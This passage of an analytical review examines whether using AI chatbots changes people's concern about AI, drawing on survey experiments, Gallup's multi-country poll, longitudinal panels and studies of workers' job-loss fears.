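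These comments changed people's views, and the change was still there days later. Compared with people who had read about fashion, those who read mostly hopeful comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read mostly critical comments were 8 points less likely. Views also shifted on using AI for decisions about food stamps and homeless shelters, but barely changed for parole or restraining orders, where opposition to AI was initially strongest.

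Workers who had been sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading the hopeful comments, and supporters became less favourable after the critical ones. By contrast, the Californian wildfires that Howe describes shifted opinion in Democratic areas but hardly at all in Republican ones. Democrats and Republicans in this sample did not differ in their views on AI in government, so they had no party position to defend. If AI becomes a partisan issue, people may respond less readily to information about it.

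The comments gave reasons for and against using AI to make decisions about people, which was what the survey asked about, while being told that an algorithm had assigned the work gave no reason for or against anything. The results therefore don't establish that information matters and experience doesn't. A comment about job losses might have affected views about food stamps no more than the algorithm did. The boss and the comments were randomized separately, so the data could also show whether having an algorithm as a boss matters more to people who have just read a reason to care about it.

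Other kinds of information have had less effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, in which 2,440 US adults read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen or how much they supported retraining or a universal basic income. Support may not have changed because a date gives people no reason to favour a particular policy.

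In an experiment for a master's thesis, *AI and the Future of Politics*, Manschein (2023) had 199 people chat freely with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, 226 watch a video about the technology, and 327 do neither. People who had chatted or watched were around 10 to 12 percentage points more likely than those who did neither to agree that the general will of the people should prevail, which Manschein used as a sign of populism. Support for redistribution did not change.

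Other measures of populism did not all move the same way, so this result may be due to chance. Populism also differs from concern about AI, although Manschein had expected populism to rise because people would fear losing status. The more useful finding is that a video had much the same effect as a chat. If that were also true of concern, using a chatbot would matter mainly as another way to learn what AI can do.

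### Newer chatbots

All of these chatbot experiments took place in 2023, when chatbots were much weaker. A better chatbot would presumably reassure people by being more useful but also worry them by doing more of their work. We can't tell from these results which effect would be larger. According to the University of St.Gallen's summary, personal job fears may rise as AI improves and companies use it more.

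The best evidence from newer models comes from an experiment with a different question. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether discussing a policy with a chatbot changes people's views of it. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Half of the topics were about chatbots, such as whether they should give offensive answers, which sources they should cite and whether they should use a person's past conversations. A randomly chosen quarter of participants talked about travel instead of their assigned topic.

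About 500 people gave their views on rules for chatbots before and after talking to a chatbot about travel. Hewitt and colleagues included this group partly because merely talking to a chatbot might teach people something about AI and so change their views. They saw a substantial change only among people who discussed the policies. Of those who discussed chatbot policy, 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

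This supports the idea that ordinary use doesn't change people's views on public questions. But many of the questions were very specific, and chatting about a trip to Portugal gives people no reason to change their minds about whether chatbots should cite the World Health Organization. The conversations were also short, with two to ten user messages. And people who sign up for online studies in the mid-2020s have probably used chatbots many times, so one more conversation adds very little to their experience.

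People may also judge a chatbot's answers separately from chatbots in general. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants used a chatbot with a tool that warned them about AI risks during use. Afterwards they saw its answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots had not changed. Of 45 participants, 27 said they were more cautious or less trusting even when the tool was off. These results compare participants' responses across two phases of the study, so something other than the warnings could have caused the change. Still, if explicit warnings make people check answers without lowering their general trust in chatbots, sessions without warnings seem unlikely to change their overall view of AI much.

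### Do the results conflict?

Set side by side, the experiments hardly overlap. A dash means that the experiment has no result on that outcome.

| Experience | Jobs | Threat to humanity | Policy on AI and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on a task from one's own occupation | More worry about the occupation, gone within two weeks | – | – |
| ChatGPT on three general work tasks | No average change in fear for one's own job | 7 to 10 points fewer see a serious threat | Less support for limiting AI, more for retraining and job guarantees |
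| Work assigned by an algorithm | – | – | No change in support for AI in government |
| A chat about travel | – | – | No substantial change in views on rules for chatbots |

Only one of these experiments included a question about anything like catastrophic risk, so the finding that use lowers this concern depends on a single question from July 2023. None measured concern about particular harms to society, such as misinformation. The closest item was the statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, which isn't specific about who benefits or what the drawbacks are.

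The results differ most clearly on policy. Three work tasks made people less willing to limit AI, while a chat about travel barely changed views on chatbot rules. The people doing the tasks got help with demanding work and could earn a bonus, so they had more reason to feel grateful for AI. They also answered a broad question, whether the government should limit some forms of AI, and general goodwill can change that answer more easily than an answer about which sources a chatbot should cite. If this is the explanation, using AI mainly changes how people feel about it, and the effect appears when a question is vague enough to answer with a feeling.

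Asking the same people for a probability of human extinction from AI would test this, since liking AI more need not change that number.

### Taking AI away

Experiments that give people a chatbot are also becoming harder to run, because so many people already use one. People who still don't use one may have firm reasons, and the ones who would start if researchers paid them are probably not typical. Researchers can instead pay regular users to stop using them.

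In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The experiment ran between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person.

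Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, well-being, social life and work, but did not report on concern about AI. Neither did a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which followed people through a month of repeated conversations with an AI and asked about their attachment to it and whether they thought it was conscious. Either team could easily have added a few questions about risk.

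If regular use keeps people calm about AI by giving them good experiences, two weeks without it should make them more concerned. If their concern stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who stop using a chatbot still remember what it can do. Having people stop can therefore show the effect of recent sessions, but it would miss most of the effect of what they have learned over the years.

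Dropout is another difficulty. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group finished the main surveys but only 74% of the one-day group did, perhaps because the two-week group was waiting for a larger payment. If the people who left differed in their views of AI, the groups would no longer be fully comparable. Researchers could check for this by asking about concern at the start.

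Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. An effect on concern would probably be smaller, judging by the 2023 experiments. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require recruiting about 1,000 people if a fifth drop out. At the rates they paid ($80 for two weeks without AI and $22.25 for completing the surveys), payments to participants would total about $65,000 at most.

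## Surveys and panels that compare users with non-users

Surveys can reach the many people who have used chatbots for years, whereas an experiment may give participants one for only half an hour. Most of these surveys find that frequent users see somewhat less risk in AI than other people do. This is partly because people who already thought well of AI started using it sooner.

### Worry and use in 37 countries

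Microsoft and the polling company Gallup are surveying people in more than 140 countries about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented the first results, from 37 countries. Optimism was more common than concern overall, but people in Western countries were unusually worried. Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

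People who had heard of AI were asked separate yes-or-no questions about whether it made them feel worried, happy, sad and so on. Antipov (2026), in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, gives the share who said they felt worried in two of the countries:

| Country | Use AI daily | Use AI less often | Have never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
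| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Daily users were the least worried in both countries. Occasional users were the most worried, more so than people who had never used AI. If the US sample had equal numbers of daily and occasional users, 74% of users would be worried, the same share as among people who had never used AI. A pollster who asked only whether people had ever used AI would then find no relationship between use and worry.

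Some of these differences could be due to chance. With around 300 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 7 points. The gap between daily and occasional users exceeds that margin in both countries, but the gap between daily users and people who have never used AI exceeds it only in Canada. Occasional users worried more than people who have never used AI, but that difference could be due to chance in either country.

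How often people use AI depends partly on what they think of it. Someone who tries a chatbot and finds it unsettling probably won't become a daily user, so people whom AI has put off will collect in the middle group. The table, read from right to left, therefore doesn't show that people became more worried when they first tried AI and then calmed down as they used it more.

Trust in AI rises steadily with use. Antipov reports that in the United States, 8% of people who have never used AI trust it completely or a lot to give accurate information, compared with 15% of people who use it less than weekly, 26% of weekly users and 45% of daily users. Daily users are 37 points more likely than people who have never used AI to trust its answers, but only 6 points less likely to be worried. Someone can rely on a chatbot for facts and still fear what AI will do to the country, which is broadly consistent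 with Slovic's two dimensions of risk.

In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup senior scientist Diego-Rosell said that frequent use goes with more trust and less worry, but "we do not know which direction that relationship runs". Experience may make people more comfortable with AI, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. Diego-Rosell also pointed out that Gallup asked only whether people trust AI to be accurate, not whether they trust it to be safe, to be fair or to act in their interests.

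### What people mean when they say they are worried

Before the survey, Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to learn how they understood the draft questions. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe three findings that affect how to read the results.

People who were asked what AI meant to them mostly talked about chatbots. Their answers about "AI" may therefore partly reflect their opinions of ChatGPT, which ordinary use is most likely to change. Answers about the AI systems of 2035 might be less strongly linked to use.

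Many people also felt hopeful and worried at once. One South African participant was proud of ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, but he was uneasy about job losses in his country and feared that "this thing is gonna kill us". He could have answered yes to feeling worried in the final survey without anyone knowing whether he meant job losses or catastrophe. A British participant worried little on their own behalf but more about jobs for people early in their careers.

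People who used AI several times a day differed strongly from those who used it once a day in what they did with it and how they felt about it. Gallup added separate answer options for the two groups, but the published results for daily users combine them. Worry among the heaviest users could therefore be much lower than 68%, or higher.

### Why heavy use and high worry go together in the West

*Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI* (Gil, 2026) reports that seven of the eight most worried countries surveyed are wealthy and Western. In the United States, 74% of people who had heard of AI were worried, followed by 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada and 63% in the United Kingdom. People in the seven countries also use AI more, with an average of 29% using it daily, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

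Within the United States and Canada, daily users worry less than occasional users, but a country's level of worry depends on much more than its number of daily users. The extra daily users in the seven Western countries make up 12% of the population. If each is 12 to 18 points less likely to worry than an occasional user, together they lower the national figure by only about 2 points.

The differences between countries are far larger. In the median country, 41% of people who had heard of AI reported at least one negative emotion about it, so no more than 41% can have been worried. The share in the United States was at least 33 points higher. Even American daily users, at 68%, are about as worried as the Dutch population as a whole. The gap between occasional and daily users is probably smaller than the gap between Canada and Singapore. As with Dablander's data on climate hazards, comparing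 countries reveals little about how experience affects a person's concern.

Heavy use doesn't seem to make a country's people worried, either. In Singapore, 46% of adults use AI daily, the highest share in the study, and Gil reports that 77% of those who had heard of AI expect it to mostly help their country. Begeek puts daily use in China at 35%, and 93% there expect AI to mostly help, compared with only 36% of Americans.

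It is not clear what explains the worry in the West. Gil suggests that rich countries have more office workers whose jobs AI could do, but notes that the International Monetary Fund considers 77% of workers in Singapore highly exposed to AI. Years of alarming headlines may also have contributed, though a panel study from the Netherlands, the second most worried country, offers some evidence against that. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same Dutch people several times in 2023 and analysed 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT from January to October of that year. People exposed to more negative coverage did not come to see ChatGPT's effect on society as more negative. However, the news in 2023 was mild compared with 2026, when staff at AI companies warned publicly about human extinction.

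Negative feelings about AI were more common than positive ones in only three countries, the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people already under stress may feel worse about everything, including AI. That seems plausible for Palestine, but it would not explain why New Zealand is among the most worried countries.

The comparison is also uneven because Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI how they felt about it. In Singapore 96% of adults had heard of it, but in Malawi only 12% had, so perhaps 120 Malawians answered. They are probably richer and more educated than other Malawians, and may be more enthusiastic about technology. As AI becomes better known in poorer countries, reported worry there could rise simply because different people are answering.

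### How the link differs between risks

Gallup's single question about worry can't show which risks seem smaller to users. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked about specific risks in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, a May 2024 survey of 1,330 US adults chosen to match the census on age, sex, education, region and race. People rated their concern about eight possible developments from 1 (not at all concerned) to 7 (extremely concerned). These included losing a satisfying job to AI, faked photos and audio in elections, telephone scams, over-policing, robots that teach young children, and robots that become conscious.

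The average concern rating was 4.45. Election fakes were the most worrying of the eight items, with almost 40% of people extremely concerned about them. People who had used a writing tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower across the eight items than similar people who had not, as if one user in four had chosen the next answer down on every question. A typical user was still more than moderately concerned.

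The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations among people who are alike on the other characteristics in the analysis. That is close to the fall in concern that Haslberger and colleagues found after people used ChatGPT for half an hour. The similarity may be a coincidence, since their British experiment measured an immediate reaction and the American survey compared people who had chosen whether to use AI.

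Users differed from non-users much more in their support for AI than in their concern about its dangers. On seven-point scales, users were 0.86 points more supportive of further AI development and rated its benefits 0.65 points higher relative to its risks. Many users seem to like AI more than non-users do without being much less worried about election fakes.

Palm and colleagues adjusted for standard variables such as sex, education, income and party, and also for attitudes, including trust in science and views on whether Silicon Valley should be free to innovate. Adjusting for attitudes removes some of the difference between users and non-users that arises because technology enthusiasts are quicker to try ChatGPT. But if using ChatGPT makes people more enthusiastic about technology in general, the adjustment also removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

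The question about use also had no option between never using such tools and using them once a week or more, so someone who had tried ChatGPT twice could not answer accurately. In Gallup's survey, the most worried people were those who used AI less than daily, and many of them would probably have had no accurate answer either.

Survey results on separate risks suggest that people who use AI more can also be more concerned about some of its risks. Gallup (2025) counted Americans as frequent users if they had used five or six kinds of AI-enabled product in the past week. These users were more positive than other people about AI's effect on medical diagnosis and treatment, with 63% expecting it to be good, but more negative about misinformation, with 75% expecting AI to make it worse. Both results would make sense if people who use AI see that it can explain a diagnosis and also write a convincing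 fake. But the products were not necessarily chatbots. Age may also matter, since young adults in the survey were more negative about AI in general, though youth alone would not explain why frequent users were more hopeful about medicine.

Familiarity may also matter less for uses of AI that are meant to be dangerous. Palm and colleagues describe a study by Horowitz and others in which people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more supportive of self-driving cars and robotic surgery, but not of autonomous weapons.

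### When worry keeps people from using AI

Selection could affect all these comparisons. Worry may keep people from using AI, and this reverse causation could entirely explain the American figures.

Suppose that 740 out of 1,000 Americans were worried about AI before anyone used it, and that 28% of the worried people and 37% of the others then became daily users. If using AI changed no one's level of concern, about 68% of the roughly 300 daily users would be worried, compared with about 77% of the other 700. These figures are close to Gallup's, so a nine-point difference in uptake between worried and unworried people would be enough to produce the gap Gallup found.

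Non-users' explanations suggest that a difference of that size is realistic. In a survey described in aidaq's *One in three uses AI at least once a week*, 44% of people who don't use AI said they lack trust in it and 13% opposed it on principle, while 54% said they relied on familiar tools such as search engines and 36% said they didn't need it. Among US workers who don't use the AI tools their employers provide, about four in ten mentioned ethical opposition, privacy concerns or doubts that AI would help, according to Daily Sabah, while 46% preferred to keep working the way they do now. So worry is one reason for avoiding AI, but habit is at least as common. Some people who give a respectable reason may also just not have got round to trying it.

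*Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* reports two online experiments, with 246 and 495 participants, in which people who saw more opportunity relative to risk in an AI application said they were more likely to use it. Their willingness also depended on whether the application was for medicine, transport, media or psychology. These answers concern imagined uses, though, and people who say they would never use a tool sometimes start when a colleague shows them how.

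#### Worry and the gap between men and women

Men use AI more than women, and researchers have mostly attributed this to differences in skills, confidence and occupation. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue that worry about society also contributes. They used a UK government survey of 4,225 people in 2023 and 4,947 different people in 2024. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes.

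The gap of about 5 points was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on society. It was 9 points among those concerned about the environment, 17 among those concerned about mental health, and 46 among those who were concerned about mental health and also said they understood AI well. The 46-point figure may be imprecise, because Stephany and Duszynski reported results for groups as small as 50 people. The margin of error for a group of 25 men and 25 women would be nearly 30 points.

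They then combined concerns about mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs into one score and tested how well it predicted frequent use. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each sort people by a series of simple questions. Among adults under 36, this score was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. The other predictors included education, occupation and how well people said they understood AI.

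None of the models predicted frequent use especially well. Given one frequent user and one other person, they identified the frequent user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking of predictors also doesn't show whether worried women use AI more or less, though the separate comparisons of groups suggest that they use it less.

Because the survey questioned different people each year, Stephany and Duszynski matched respondents in 2023 with similar respondents in 2024. Among women aged 18 to 35, greater optimism about AI's effect on society went with a rise in uptake from 14% to 34%. The corresponding rise among men of that age, from 22% to 38%, was not statistically significant. But the two rises, of 20 and 16 points, are so similar that they are little evidence of a difference between the sexes. Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge that their analysis also can't show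 whether optimism or use came first.

They argue that someone who avoids AI because of its effect on privacy or mental health may be responding reasonably to real harms, so they do not treat women's worry as a mistake to correct. If they are right, part of what looks in surveys like users getting used to AI is due to cautious people not using it.

Concern about AI could affect how much people use it, while use also affects concern. A worried person who avoids AI would miss the uneventful sessions that might have reassured them, while an optimist would have hundreds. A small initial difference in concern would then grow over the years, and a one-time survey would show only the resulting gap.

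### The same people before and after ChatGPT

A panel study can show what people thought before they started using chatbots. Danish researchers surveyed adults in the Central Denmark region in spring 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and questioned the same 5,899 people again in 2024. They asked whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. By 2024, 1,195 of them (20%) had used ChatGPT.

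These were the two groups' answers in 2022:

| View of AI in healthcare in 2022 | Had tried ChatGPT by 2024 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 62% | 35% |
| Benefits and risks are equal | 17% | 19% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Don't know | 19% | 43% |

The future users were 27 points more likely to see a net benefit before any of them could have used ChatGPT. Surveying people only in 2024 might have made this existing difference look like an effect of ChatGPT. Few people in either group thought the risks were greater than the benefits, so those who didn't go on to use ChatGPT were mostly undecided rather than afraid. The undecided included everyone who had never heard of AI in 2022.

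Over the two years, the share of people who saw a net benefit fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw a net risk rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. Both users and non-users became more cautious, but the shift was smaller among users.

ChatGPT seems to have made the most difference to people who were undecided. Of the 226 who later tried it, 65 (29%) came to see a net benefit, compared with 14% of the 2,010 who did not. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighted the sample to resemble the region's population, users had about three times the odds of moving to that view instead of staying undecided.

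Without the weights, undecided people who tried ChatGPT also had more than twice the odds of coming to see a net *risk*, but the weighted analysis did not show this clearly. It is therefore unclear whether trying ChatGPT mainly made undecided people more favourable or mainly led them to form an opinion either way. The second possibility would fit the idea that using a technology makes it less unknown but not necessarily less frightening.

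Among people who already had a view in 2022, those who tried ChatGPT were no more likely than non-users to shift towards seeing benefits or risks, but they were less likely to say "don't know" in 2024. This resembles the finding by Myers and colleagues that people who were not very engaged with climate change learned most from experience. Only about 32 of the users started out seeing a net risk, so the panel provides very little evidence about whether ChatGPT reassures people who are already worried.

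Another limitation is that the researchers asked about ChatGPT only in 2024, so they don't know when people first used it. An undecided person might have read an encouraging article about AI in hospitals, become more positive about AI and then tried ChatGPT. That person would look the same in the data as someone who became more positive because they used ChatGPT. A third survey in 2023 would have helped to tell the two apart.

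The participants were also unusual. About half had diabetes, because the panel began as a study of that disease, and the average age was 61 among users and 66 among non-users. Only 13% of the users used ChatGPT often. People can easily imagine AI doing good in healthcare, so someone who came to welcome it in hospitals may not have become calmer about its effect on elections.

#### A panel with six surveys

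Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, have collected data that could better show whether using chatbots changes concern about AI. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* (Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues) describes six surveys of Americans, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025. The topics include the risks and opportunities that people see in AI, their trust in it, and their willingness to hand tasks over to it (Henestrosa, 2025, *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*).

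With six surveys, the researchers can test whether use affects worry and whether worry affects use. If heavy and light users of AI are equally worried in November but the heavy users are less worried by January, that points to an effect of use. If worried people cut back more by January than calm people who used AI just as heavily in November, that points to an effect of worry. The two-month gap is also short enough to tell roughly which change came first.

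Faller and colleagues say that data collection is finished and several analyses are in progress. There appear to be no published results yet on whether use changes the risks people see.

The panel started with 1,007 people and ended with 514, and people who lost interest in AI may have been the first to stop answering. About 76% were users, and the researchers excluded non-users who had no intention of starting, the people most likely to be avoiding AI out of worry. The final sample can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.12, but it could miss one as small as the average correlation between experience and opinion in climate research.

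### Use and concern about human survival

None of these surveys measured whether users and non-users differ in their concern about human extinction. Palm and colleagues came closest by asking about robots becoming conscious, but whether an AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it is dangerous.

No pollster, including Quinnipiac and CBS News, appears to have broken down concern about human survival by how much people use AI. National totals can't show whether users and non-users differ, because the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely could in principle be nearly all users or nearly all non-users. The only direct evidence is one question in the 2023 British experiment.

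Pollsters could fix this cheaply by adding one question about chatbot use. The answers should separate daily from occasional users, as Gallup's did. If a poll the size of Jain's (3,008 voters) were split evenly between users and non-users, it could reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points between them in belief that extinction is likely.

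## Use of AI at work and fear of losing one's job

People who use AI worry slightly less about AI in general than people who don't, but they think they are more likely to lose their own jobs to it. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from a survey of 25,146 US workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, at work. The survey asked workers for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job because of generative AI in the next two years.

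Workers who used AI in their jobs put their risk of losing their job at 25% on average, compared with 18% for workers who did not. Much of this gap comes from people who feel almost completely safe. Among non-users, 53% put the risk below 5%, compared with 40% of users. If these people gave 2% on average, the remaining non-users averaged about 36% and the remaining users about 40%, which is not a large difference. Only 10% of users thought they were more likely than not to lose their job.

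The averages are probably too high. In 2024, US workers put their chance of losing their job for *any* reason in the next year at 13%, which comes to about 24% over two years. AI alone can hardly account for 20 of those 24 points. People may give a higher figure when asked about a single dramatic cause than when asked to divide their total risk among all causes. The difference between users and non-users is therefore more informative than either average.

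Among users, risk estimates also rose with hours of use. Someone who used AI for ten more hours a week put their risk 3.2 percentage points higher than a person of the same sex, race, age, education and broad occupational group.

### Learning by watching AI work

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do their job. A programmer who watches a chatbot write a working program sees it do the work their employer pays them for, while a manager who asks it to tidy up a report mostly sees their own work go faster.

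To support this, they split users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half, and compared what each half used AI for:

| Task | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
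| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

If the halves are equal in size, 57% of people who used AI for programming were in the more fearful half, compared with 41% of people who used it for writing.

The rest of the table fits the explanation less well. Equipment maintenance has the most lopsided split, with about 65% of its users in the more fearful half, yet a chatbot cannot change a worn bearing. Software developers, whose core task is programming, put their risk at 26%, barely above the average for all users. Secretaries and lawyers both use AI heavily for writing, but the secretaries put their risk at 28% and the lawyers at 11%. (These figures are rough, since the survey included only 26 secretaries and 69 lawyers.)

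Writing is also a core task in many jobs. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment became more worried about their occupations after ChatGPT did writing tasks typical of their work. So the type of task may matter less than whether the task makes up most of what the worker has to offer. The survey didn't measure that directly.

Other surveys suggest that people who use AI at work notice it both taking over tasks and creating new ones. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) covers 26,104 European workers who use a computer in their jobs. AI users were 12.9 percentage points more likely than similar non-users in the same kind of occupation to say they had lost tasks to technology, and 10.1 points more likely to say it had created tasks for them. A worker who has experienced both could reasonably conclude that their job will change a great deal without disappearing.

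### Other explanations for the gap

Alternatively, people in exposed occupations, where AI can do more of the work, may both use it more and have better reason to fear it. Hartley and colleagues found an average estimated risk of 21% in the more exposed occupations and 16% in the less exposed ones. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and half of the workers in the first and a fifth in the second use AI. Then 71% of users and 38% of non-users would be in the more exposed occupations, and the 5-point difference in risk would add less than 2 points to the gap between users and non-users. A finer measure of exposure might explain more of the gap, since paralegals and judges both count as legal workers.

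Hours of use don't explain the whole gap either. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which at 0.32 points an hour corresponds to 1.6 of the 7 points. It would take about 22 hours a week to account for all 7. People may misremember their hours, which would make the estimate of 0.32 too low. But even if the effects of hours and exposure don't overlap at all, they add up to only about half the gap.

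Some of the remaining link between AI use and fear of job loss could still come from what people learn by using AI. People probably learn most in their first few sessions, so fear should jump between those who never use AI and those who use it a little. But the same jump would appear if users were already more worried before they started using AI.

Workers who use AI heavily may have feared for their jobs before they started, because worry can lead people to practise. An accountant who reads that AI will replace accountants may decide to master it before their colleagues do. Employers can also cause both the use and the fear. Hartley and colleagues point out that companies in trouble may push their staff to adopt AI to get more done with fewer people. When they study layoffs, they avoid this problem by measuring how exposed an occupation is to AI instead of how much its workers use it. Their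 comparison of hours and fear doesn't avoid it. An employee who has to use AI for 20 hours a week at a struggling company has a good reason to expect job cuts, whatever they think of the chatbot.

The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. The first wave didn't ask about job loss, the next four asked only users, and the March 2026 wave asked everyone who had heard of generative AI. If the users' 25% includes answers from earlier waves, it may be out of date. Fear seems to have been rising. Fortune (2026) reports Gallup figures showing that the share of workers who said technology was "not at all likely" to eliminate their job within five years fell from about six in ten in 2023 to half in 2025. Older answers would therefore understate users' fear and make the gap look too small, so they can't be the reason for the gap. The result for hours isn't affected because it compares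 users only with each other.

### Why the employer matters

In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis also finds more fear among AI users, based on a Gallup panel of US workers. Those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say their job was very likely to disappear within five years. The pattern held in most of the four waves between 2023 and early 2026. The gap was never large in absolute terms, peaking at 6.7 percentage points in 2024, because usually only 3% to 4% of all workers were this pessimistic.

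Frequent users were more afraid than infrequent users, but the gap was much smaller among people who felt respected at work or thought their organization cared about their wellbeing. These differences also appeared when Gallup followed the same workers over time. Among infrequent users, good management made little difference to fear of AI.

This makes sense if workers combine two judgments, whether AI can do their job and whether their employer would then get rid of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regular use raises workers' estimate of the chance that AI can do their job from 10% to 50%. A worker who trusts their employer sees a 10% chance of being let go if it can, so their estimated risk of losing the job to AI rises from 1% to 5%. A worker who doesn't trust their employer puts that chance at 40%, so their estimated risk rises from 4% to 20%. Trust therefore made a 3-point difference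 before they used AI regularly and a 15-point difference afterwards, which is roughly the pattern Makridis describes.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who find work through online platforms and have no employer who might keep them on out of loyalty. Of the 21 who used AI, 13 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, compared with 3 of the 9 who didn't use it. One graphic designer said AI could make a logo in 15 minutes, when it used to take three to five days. The sample is far too small to establish a difference between the two groups, but the interviews show that some people keep using a tool they expect to take work from them.

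Gallup also found that 18% of all US employees thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23% among those whose employer had adopted AI. An employer's decision to adopt AI may itself worry staff, including those who never use it.

### More surveys, and what they count as fear

Surveys in other countries and of other groups mostly point the same way, but several of them measure something other than fear.

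*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. In Denmark and especially India, people who used AI at work saw more threat to their own jobs (by 0.28 standard deviations) but less threat to society (by 0.17). The Indian sample came from an online panel in which 77% had degrees, so it doesn't represent Indian workers in general.

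Across the four countries, 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers thought AI would probably replace their job within ten years. Many of them did not seem to dread it. Of those who expected to be replaced, around half of the people who valued work mainly for purpose, company or status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with only 23% of those who worked mainly for pay. People in the first group may expect to move into better jobs, though some may have answered carelessly.

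So people can give a high estimate of job loss without being concerned about it, but the two often go together. In the Gallup panel, the same worker reported more burnout and less job satisfaction when they thought their job was at risk than when they did not. Each difference was a little under 0.2 standard deviations.

In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) argues that using AI makes people apply their worries about workers in general to themselves. Ford reanalysed Pew data on 5,145 employed Americans. Among those who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy users expected a major impact on themselves, compared with 49% of lighter users. Among everyone else, about 9% of both heavy and lighter users expected a major impact on themselves.

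Ford calls this concern, but the survey asked only whether the impact would be major, and a worker who expected AI to double their output could also have said yes. The data are from December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, so people who said they used AI several times a day are very unlikely to have meant chatbots. The result is therefore better evidence about people who notice AI around them than about people who have watched a chatbot do their work.

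Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analyses open-ended answers from users of the company's chatbot, Claude. It compares people whose work AI had affected differently, but it can't compare users with non-users. Those who described the largest gains in speed were more likely to see a threat to their job than those who described modest gains. The learning explanation predicts this, because a task that takes a tenth of the time may need only a tenth as many workers.

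People whom AI had slowed down were also more worried, which the learning explanation doesn't predict. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work but feared that it would spread through their fields anyway. They thought they could still lose work to it, because clients might accept something worse if it was cheap. These patterns are tentative, because Anthropic didn't ask people directly about speed or job loss but used Claude to infer both from what they happened to mention.

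### Error or foresight?

Hartley and colleagues also examined whether AI was already putting people out of work. They compared occupations that AI could affect more with those it could affect less, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For every ten percentage points more AI use they expected in an occupation, based on its tasks, employers posted 2.7% fewer vacancies, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Both true effects could easily be zero. The researchers can rule out that vacancies fell by more than about 8%, or that the monthly share of workers becoming unemployed rose by more than about 0.37 points.

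The conclusion that workers' fears "are not borne out" is premature. The workers were predicting the next two years, a period that ends in 2027 for the earliest predictions and in March 2028 for the latest, but the vacancy data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025.

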